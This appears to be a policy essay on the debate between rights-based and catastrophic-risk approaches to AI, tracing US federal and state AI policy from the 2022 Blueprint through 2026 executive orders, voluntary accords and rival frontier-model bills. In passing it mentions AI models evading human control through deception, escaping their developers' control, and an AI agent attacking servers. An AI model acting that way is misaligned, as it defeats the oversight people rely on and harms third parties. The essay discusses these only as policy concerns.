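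If a faulty algorithm denies a woman a mortgage, she is owed an explanation, and telling her that the same money bought a small reduction in the risk of extinction doesn't give her one. Some critics call such harms existential for the person who suffers them, as Vice President Kamala Harris did in a 2023 speech. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* draws on liberal political philosophy to argue more carefully that power over others "needs to be justified to the people it will affect". Adding up harms and benefits doesn't provide that justification. If the total includes future generations, as many people who worry about extinction think it should, it becomes so large that almost no present harm could outweigh it.

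However, people who might die in a catastrophe also have rights, including a claim against a company that risks their lives without asking them. That claim justifies strict limits on the developer without adding up harms across billions of people, but it is no reason to deny the mortgage applicant an explanation.

### Industry interest

Many critics suspect that talk of extinction suits AI companies. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which helps to attract investors and staff. Executives who warn of extinction get invited to advise on the rules, while copyright, privacy and pay get little attention. On this argument, people should distrust a claim that serves those who spread it, and should give catastrophe less weight.

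Nelson has come to hold a version of this view. In BigDATAwire's *People to Watch 2025* (2025), she called the idea of a general AI turning against humans "an industry talking point". She thought companies wanted people to believe the technology was smarter than humans, and so to feel confused about how to control it.

One reply is that a claim can be useful to a company and also true. The company's motive is a reason to check the claim with people who don't share that motive. Many academics with no company to promote signed the 2023 extinction statement, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could criticize the industry freely.

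The companies' behavior also fits the theory badly. OpenAI opposed SB 53 and asked for a stronger law only after the Hugging Face attack. It had also opposed SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed partly because of the burden on AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues note that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the risks of their products. Some AI executives do the same. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and that he was skeptical of futuristic predictions. His position is very close to that of the critics of extinction talk. If being convenient for a company counted against an argument, the critics' argument would be weakened too.

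A narrower version of the suspicion is easier to defend. A company may welcome general talk of distant dangers, which commits it to nothing, and still fight a law with deadlines and fines. The laws a company supports are therefore better evidence of its intentions than the dangers it talks about.

### False choice

The remaining argument is that neither present harms nor catastrophe needs to come first, because both have the same causes, such as companies racing to release products and answering to nobody when those products fail. The same remedies, such as testing and outside audits, also work against both.

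The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has developed the most detailed account of how present harms and catastrophe might connect. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system overwhelms humanity fairly suddenly, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms weaken institutions and make one another worse until a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had made a related case in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), arguing that existing AI could raise the danger from other known threats.

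Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040, after deepfakes have ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has put huge numbers of people out of work. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, governments are too busy with crises at home to respond jointly, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each of these problems might have been manageable without the others.

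One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That makes a global crisis more plausible, but the claim that a collapse would be permanent still needs a separate argument. The trigger in the scenario is also a huge cyberattack, which the catastrophic-risk approach already covers, but Kasirzadeh adds a reason to care about the condition of the society it hits.

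The account also connects some present harms to catastrophe much better than others. Surveillance and disinformation are central to it, but it is hard to see how a biased mortgage program would cause civilization to collapse. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. The applicant's claim to fair treatment shouldn't depend on such a link either, because the lender owes her that treatment even if society is stable.

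Some evidence suggests that researchers already work across the divide. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, an everyday engineering problem. But the review searched for the word "robust", which is common in papers on noisy data, and left out online forums and most papers that hadn't been peer-reviewed, where researchers who worry about extinction often publish. It shows that plenty of practical safety research exists, but is much weaker evidence of how the whole field divides its effort.

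Remedies do overlap. Testing before release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers help with both kinds of harm. They also compete in at least three ways:

- *Technical effort.* Cleaning biased or toxic material out of training data may do nothing to stop a model from escaping its developer's control, as Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge.
- *Organization.* Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, but a network of separate watchdogs for accumulating harms. A government can have both, though it has to pay for and staff both.
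- *Openness.* A person can contest a decision only if they know how the system works, while a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help an attacker. SB 53's confidential incident reports show which way a legislature may lean.

In principle, therefore, policymakers can address both present harms and catastrophic risks, but with limited budgets they often have to choose. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh advises keeping unlikely catastrophes in view while giving prominence to risks that people can already measure. This is sensible, but it still puts measurable risks ahead of unlikely catastrophes.

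### Nelson's alternative

Nelson has responded by widening what counts as safety. In her May 2023 interview with Stening, she described a "spectrum of risks" that ran from discrimination to bad actors and people who "just don't know what they're doing" with a powerful tool. She said the jury was "still out on superintelligence" and that she wasn't "terribly compelled" by claims that nobody could understand or control AI. She wanted to take the scientists who made such claims seriously, but also to push them to use their brilliance to build something better. Her 2025 remark about an industry talking point was much harsher.

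Two months after the interview, she and the philosopher Seth Lazar published their article in *Science*. They argued that limiting both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI requires a sociotechnical approach, which treats an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it. They did not ask researchers to stop working on the potential dangers.

She has since developed this into "thick alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and in line with human values. Nelson thinks the usual technical version is thin, because it tries to encode values in a model without looking closely at how people will use it. She borrowed the contrast from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who held that a "thick" description of what people do must include what it means to them.

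Nelson's main example in *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026), a podcast with Caroline Green, is the chatbot. Companies presumably tested their chatbots and got fairly reliable answers, yet people used them as therapists and companions, in some cases with fatal results. Companies taking a thick approach would have expected this, since it is very human to confide in something that talks back. Nelson admits that the approach wouldn't prevent every harm. Despite her doubts about existential risk, she also runs a working group on AI policy that includes people worried about it.

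Wider participation also has support within technical AI safety research. At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, the safety researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT argued for it using a mathematical result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) explain the result in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. It concerns a designer who cares about several things but can measure only some of them, and a system that maximizes what she measures. Under mild assumptions, the system eventually makes her arbitrarily worse off, because it keeps sacrificing the things she left out.

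In a toy example, a system divides 10 units of effort between two goods, *a* and *b*, and people's true welfare is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each good matters more as it gets scarcer. An even split gives a welfare of about 3.2. If the designer measures only *a*, the system keeps moving effort away from *b*. When *b* reaches 0.01, welfare is about −2.3, and it falls without limit as *b* approaches zero.

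Hadfield-Menell argues that *a* and *b* could be the concerns of two different groups. The system then makes the group its designers forgot worse off, rather than just leaving it without the benefits. The theorem used to warn of a runaway optimizer is therefore also an argument for asking more people what they care about. Members of the workshop audience pointed out that this depends on the goods being independent. If improving *a* also improves *b*, the neglected group may be fine.

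Anthropic has tried a version of this. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a model. It then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's own rules. The two performed equally well, and the model trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias. The reported comparison covered performance and bias, not whether public input would help keep a more capable model under control.

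## How US policy moved from the Blueprint to frontier models, and how commentators read it

In July 2023, nine months after the Blueprint, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, to guard the models against theft, and to support research on bias and privacy. Eight more companies had joined by the autumn. Like the Blueprint, the commitments were not legally binding, but they involved a much smaller group, mostly companies building very capable general-purpose models. The Blueprint was for anyone who used software to make important decisions about people, including landlords screening tenants.

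### Biden's order

President Biden covered both approaches in a single document when he signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. The order sets out eight principles. The first is that AI must be safe and secure, and it singles out biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The fourth concerns equity and civil rights, and it names the Blueprint as a step to build on. The order treats the Blueprint as a civil rights document and does not cite it under safety, even though the Blueprint's own first principle is safe and effective systems.

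The order's frontier-model section covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against such uses still counted. Developers had to tell the government when they were training one, how they were protecting it, and what their safety tests had found. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets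 a president demand information from industry. Developers didn't need permission to release a model, even if they had found and reported that it could help someone make a pathogen.

The civil-rights part of the order worked through agencies. Biden told the Justice Department to examine the use of AI in policing and sentencing, the Labor Department to write guidance on hiring by federal contractors, and the housing department to write guidance on tenant screening. Lander and Nelson had worried about several of these kinds of decisions in 2021. The order gave the rights-based approach plenty of space, but most of the results were studies or guidance on existing laws. The catastrophic-risk approach got more of the order's compulsory force, because the reporting rule put a new duty on private companies.

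### Harris in London

Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London, the day before she appeared at Britain's AI Safety Summit. According to the White House transcript, she began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and "AI-formulated bio-weapons", which she said people often call existential threats. Then she described a man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, the family of a young father imprisoned because of biased face recognition, and democracy when people can't tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety has to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

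The summit was mainly about frontier models, and Harris cleverly used the occasion to make it harder for anyone there to treat a wrongful imprisonment as outside their responsibility. The same day, she backed up her definition by announcing the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its founding remit, as described in the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives*, covered both "dangerous capabilities" and "harmful algorithmic discrimination". The remit did not treat the two quite equally, because the Institute would evaluate models itself but on discrimination would write technical guidance for other regulators.

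Harris's speech blurs the meaning of "existential". The patient's loss of his health plan may be desperate, and could even kill him, but unlike extinction it can be reversed on appeal. She also applied the term to weapons that endanger millions, which could cause a terrible catastrophe without threatening humanity's existence. She didn't mention AI escaping human control, which is central to many arguments about extinction.

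Harris's definition also doesn't help officials set priorities. "We must manage all these dangers" is a fine aspiration, but an official with one budget and twenty staff still has to decide whether they test models for bioweapons knowledge or audit insurers. Harris could have made the patient's case without the word "existential", because what his insurer owes him doesn't depend on whether his loss resembles extinction.

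### Two kinds of risk in one memo

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, made part of this agenda binding on them. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memo by OMB's director usually known as M-24-10, required agencies to follow minimum practices when they use "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" AI.

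AI was rights-impacting if an agency relied on it for decisions that seriously affect someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to services, such as whether to cut off a benefit. It was safety-impacting if it could endanger lives, the environment or critical infrastructure, for example by controlling a dam. Agencies had to test and monitor both kinds of AI and complete an impact assessment. For rights-impacting systems, they also had to look for unfair disparities between groups, tell people about decisions that went against them, and offer human review. An agency that couldn't comply by December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it got an extension or a waiver.

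In the safety-impacting class, "safety" meant roughly what it had meant in the Blueprint, that systems should work and not hurt anyone. The class had little to do with catastrophic risk from frontier models. An agency could summarize its correspondence with a model that could provide detailed information about nerve agents, and that use would fall into neither class.

M-24-10 was therefore the closest the federal government came to an enforceable Blueprint, but it fell far short of a bill of rights. As Young made clear, it governed only agencies' own use of AI, excluded national security systems, and created no rights for the public, so a person wronged by an agency could not sue under it. The memo only made recommendations about purchasing, which Lander and Nelson had wanted to use to influence suppliers. OMB issued binding purchasing rules that autumn, only months before the administration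 changed.

### Why frontier models moved up the agenda

In her London speech, Harris described all this as continuity, saying the administration had created the AI Bill of Rights and that Biden's order was "building on that". Her description is accurate for M-24-10 and the order's civil-rights sections, but it doesn't explain the reporting rule, which has no real precedent in the Blueprint.

Harris hinted at another explanation, that policy changed because the technology did, when she dated the earlier work to a time "before generative AI captured global attention". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the Blueprint appeared, and many legislators had never used anything like it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, gives a similar account of what followed. OpenAI called for licenses for powerful models, the European Union rushed to fit generative models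 into its AI Act, and governments met for the safety summit.

Politico's account was less friendly. In October 2023, its reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics in the article feared that this network was shifting attention from present harms to speculative ones, and to licensing rules that would suit the leading AI companies. In December, Bordelon reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organization that had received Open Philanthropy grants, had helped draft the order's reporting requirements.

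That is evidence of influence, and it helps explain why the order asked for these particular reports. It is weaker evidence that civil rights lost out, because the same order dealt with bias and fraud, as Swoboda and colleagues note. Showing displacement would require finding civil-rights provisions that the drafters cut or deprived of resources to make room for the new ones. ChatGPT seems to better explain why frontier models reached the agenda in 2023, while the funders' network seems to partly explain what Washington then did about them. The catastrophic-risk side also lost its main gain within fifteen months, which counts against the idea of a lasting takeover.

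### Both approaches lose in 2025

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Three days later he ordered officials to review every policy and action taken under it (Federal Register, 2025). The reporting duty for frontier developers ended, along with the instructions on hiring, housing and policing.

Part of the rights-based approach unexpectedly survived in M-25-21, the memo that OMB issued in April to replace M-24-10. It told agencies to speed up their use of AI "while maintaining strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". It also merged the two classes into one, "high-impact AI". Jordan (2025) explains in *Accelerating Federal AI* that this covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that can materially affect a person's rights or safety. The memo kept the requirements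 for testing, impact assessments and a way to appeal, but dropped the separate duties to check for disparities between groups and to offer an opt-out. If a federal algorithm wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, that person is still supposed to get a hearing, but the agency is under much less pressure to find out whether the same error keeps happening to others in the same group.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new center kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers through voluntary agreements with developers, but discrimination was no longer part of its remit. Harris had tried to keep the first group of dangers from dominating the subject, and her approach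 of addressing the full spectrum of AI risks had lasted about a year and a half.

Trump also used federal purchasing to influence AI, but for nearly the opposite purpose. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among his AI policies a July 2025 order that stops the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". Lander and Nelson had wanted federal buyers to insist on tests for bias against groups of people. The order instead targeted political bias and treated diversity, equity and inclusion as a leading example of it.

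### Mythos and the 2026 order

Early in 2026 the White House seemed to have little interest in either approach. In March it published a framework for national AI legislation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists children, communities, creators, free speech and the workforce among the framework's main topics.

Then in April Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. This alarmed federal officials and led the White House "to reverse course and back some safety measures", according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, calls the change remarkable, since officials had spent months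 dismissing such concerns and mostly trying to override state safety laws.

The new policy is in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. It works in this order:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
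3. The developer may give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that hospitals, banks and utilities can strengthen their defenses early.

All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license or permit. It improves on Biden's order in one respect, because it classifies models by what they can do rather than how much computation went into them, but it is narrower in most others. Biden's definition covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while Trump's test measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could teach a novice to make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The order also has no civil-rights provisions.

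The announcement of Mythos in April brought back one part of the catastrophic-risk approach, the part closest to ordinary national security. Nothing comparable happened for the rights-based approach. It is hard to imagine what could have, since biased rejections accumulate over thousands of separate decisions rather than appearing in a single event.

### Self-policing

By September, after the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, many campaigners thought the administration's voluntary measures were far too weak. A letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called for the government to set mandatory safety standards and require independent audits. It said advanced systems now posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, as well as AI safety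 groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

Those organizations usually campaign on consumer protection and democracy, and their signatures suggest that the 2023 quarrel had softened. However, they had come together largely on catastrophic-risk terms. The letter mentions users companies have already endangered and lists child safety among other measures that deserve attention, but its requests do not include protection against discrimination.

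Trump responded two weeks later with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. "They understand that they have to self-police," Trump said (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

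The accord resembles the Blueprint. In 2022 the White House suggested that policymakers could write the Blueprint's measures into law, and in 2026 the accord's signers agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Critics called the Blueprint toothless, and the same criticism applies to the accord. The accord set no dates, but it is easier to check than the Blueprint because it has only six signers, who have since agreed to deadlines.

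### Three bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a firmer proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, much as SB 53 does. In exchange, it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

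That bargain divided even people who liked the safety provisions. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its preemption of state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk but told reporters that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection, according to a story carried by ArcaMax. In July the sponsors introduced the frontier-oversight part separately as the FRONTIER Act, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

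By 4 December the revised FRONTIER Act had two rival bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
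| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main constraint | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government-set standards that models must meet |

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. CAISI, which the administration renamed in 2025 to play down safety, would then have more power over AI companies than it had as the Safety Institute. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is the closest the three bills come to the recourse that Lander and Nelson wanted, though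 it seems better suited to a company whose servers are attacked by an AI agent than to a rejected job applicant.

Hashim thinks its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Maloy is also its only Republican backer. The catastrophic-risk approach dominates the federal agenda, but it has no federal statute yet because none of the three bills has become law.

At the federal level, the catastrophic-risk approach has survived better than the rights-based one, though much of what survived is voluntary. Senator Ed Markey introduced an AI Civil Rights Act in 2024, but that Congress ended without a vote on it. The remaining federal protections are M-25-21, which covers the government's own systems, and older laws such as Title VII. The Justice Department is trying to narrow the part of Title VII that matters most for algorithms.

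### The states

State legislatures have continued to pursue both approaches. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how New York and Illinois have joined California in passing frontier-model laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS sees signs of a consensus in this, since even governments that disagree about regulation keep settling on published safety frameworks. The three laws apply largely to the same few companies, so the third may add little protection, but it makes this kind of regulation harder to abolish.

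Rights-based laws are older and much more varied. New York City passed one in November 2021, a month after the Wired article. It requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, publication of the selection rates for different groups, and notice to applicants. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 to forbid employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using zip codes as a stand-in for race and other protected traits. Lander and Nelson had described almost the same problem in mortgage lending. Texas passed a narrower law in 2025. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate, and specifies that unequal effects alone don't prove intent. The hiring tool in the Wired article, which nobody had designed to reject women, would probably be lawful under that provision.

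Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024, was the most ambitious state law and the closest to the Blueprint. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. It also entitled people to an explanation of an adverse decision and a chance to appeal. Businesses objected that it would be costly and vague, and the legislature postponed it. It had still not taken effect when SB 53 came into force in January 2026.

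It had also become a federal target. When Trump signed his December 2025 order against state AI laws, he cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example and said it might force models to produce false results. Six months later, the Great American AI Act's preemption clause targeted laws on model development, which endangered SB 53 and laws modeled on it more than the hiring rules. Both approaches have faced federal threats, but only the frontier laws have since gained support in all three leading bills in Congress.

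Even so, the rights-based approach has held up better in the states than at the federal level. Illinois's rule on AI and discrimination applies even to employers that have never trained a model, while the frontier laws place duties on only a few developers. Job applicants in Illinois can also bring complaints in their own names, which SB 53 lets almost nobody do.
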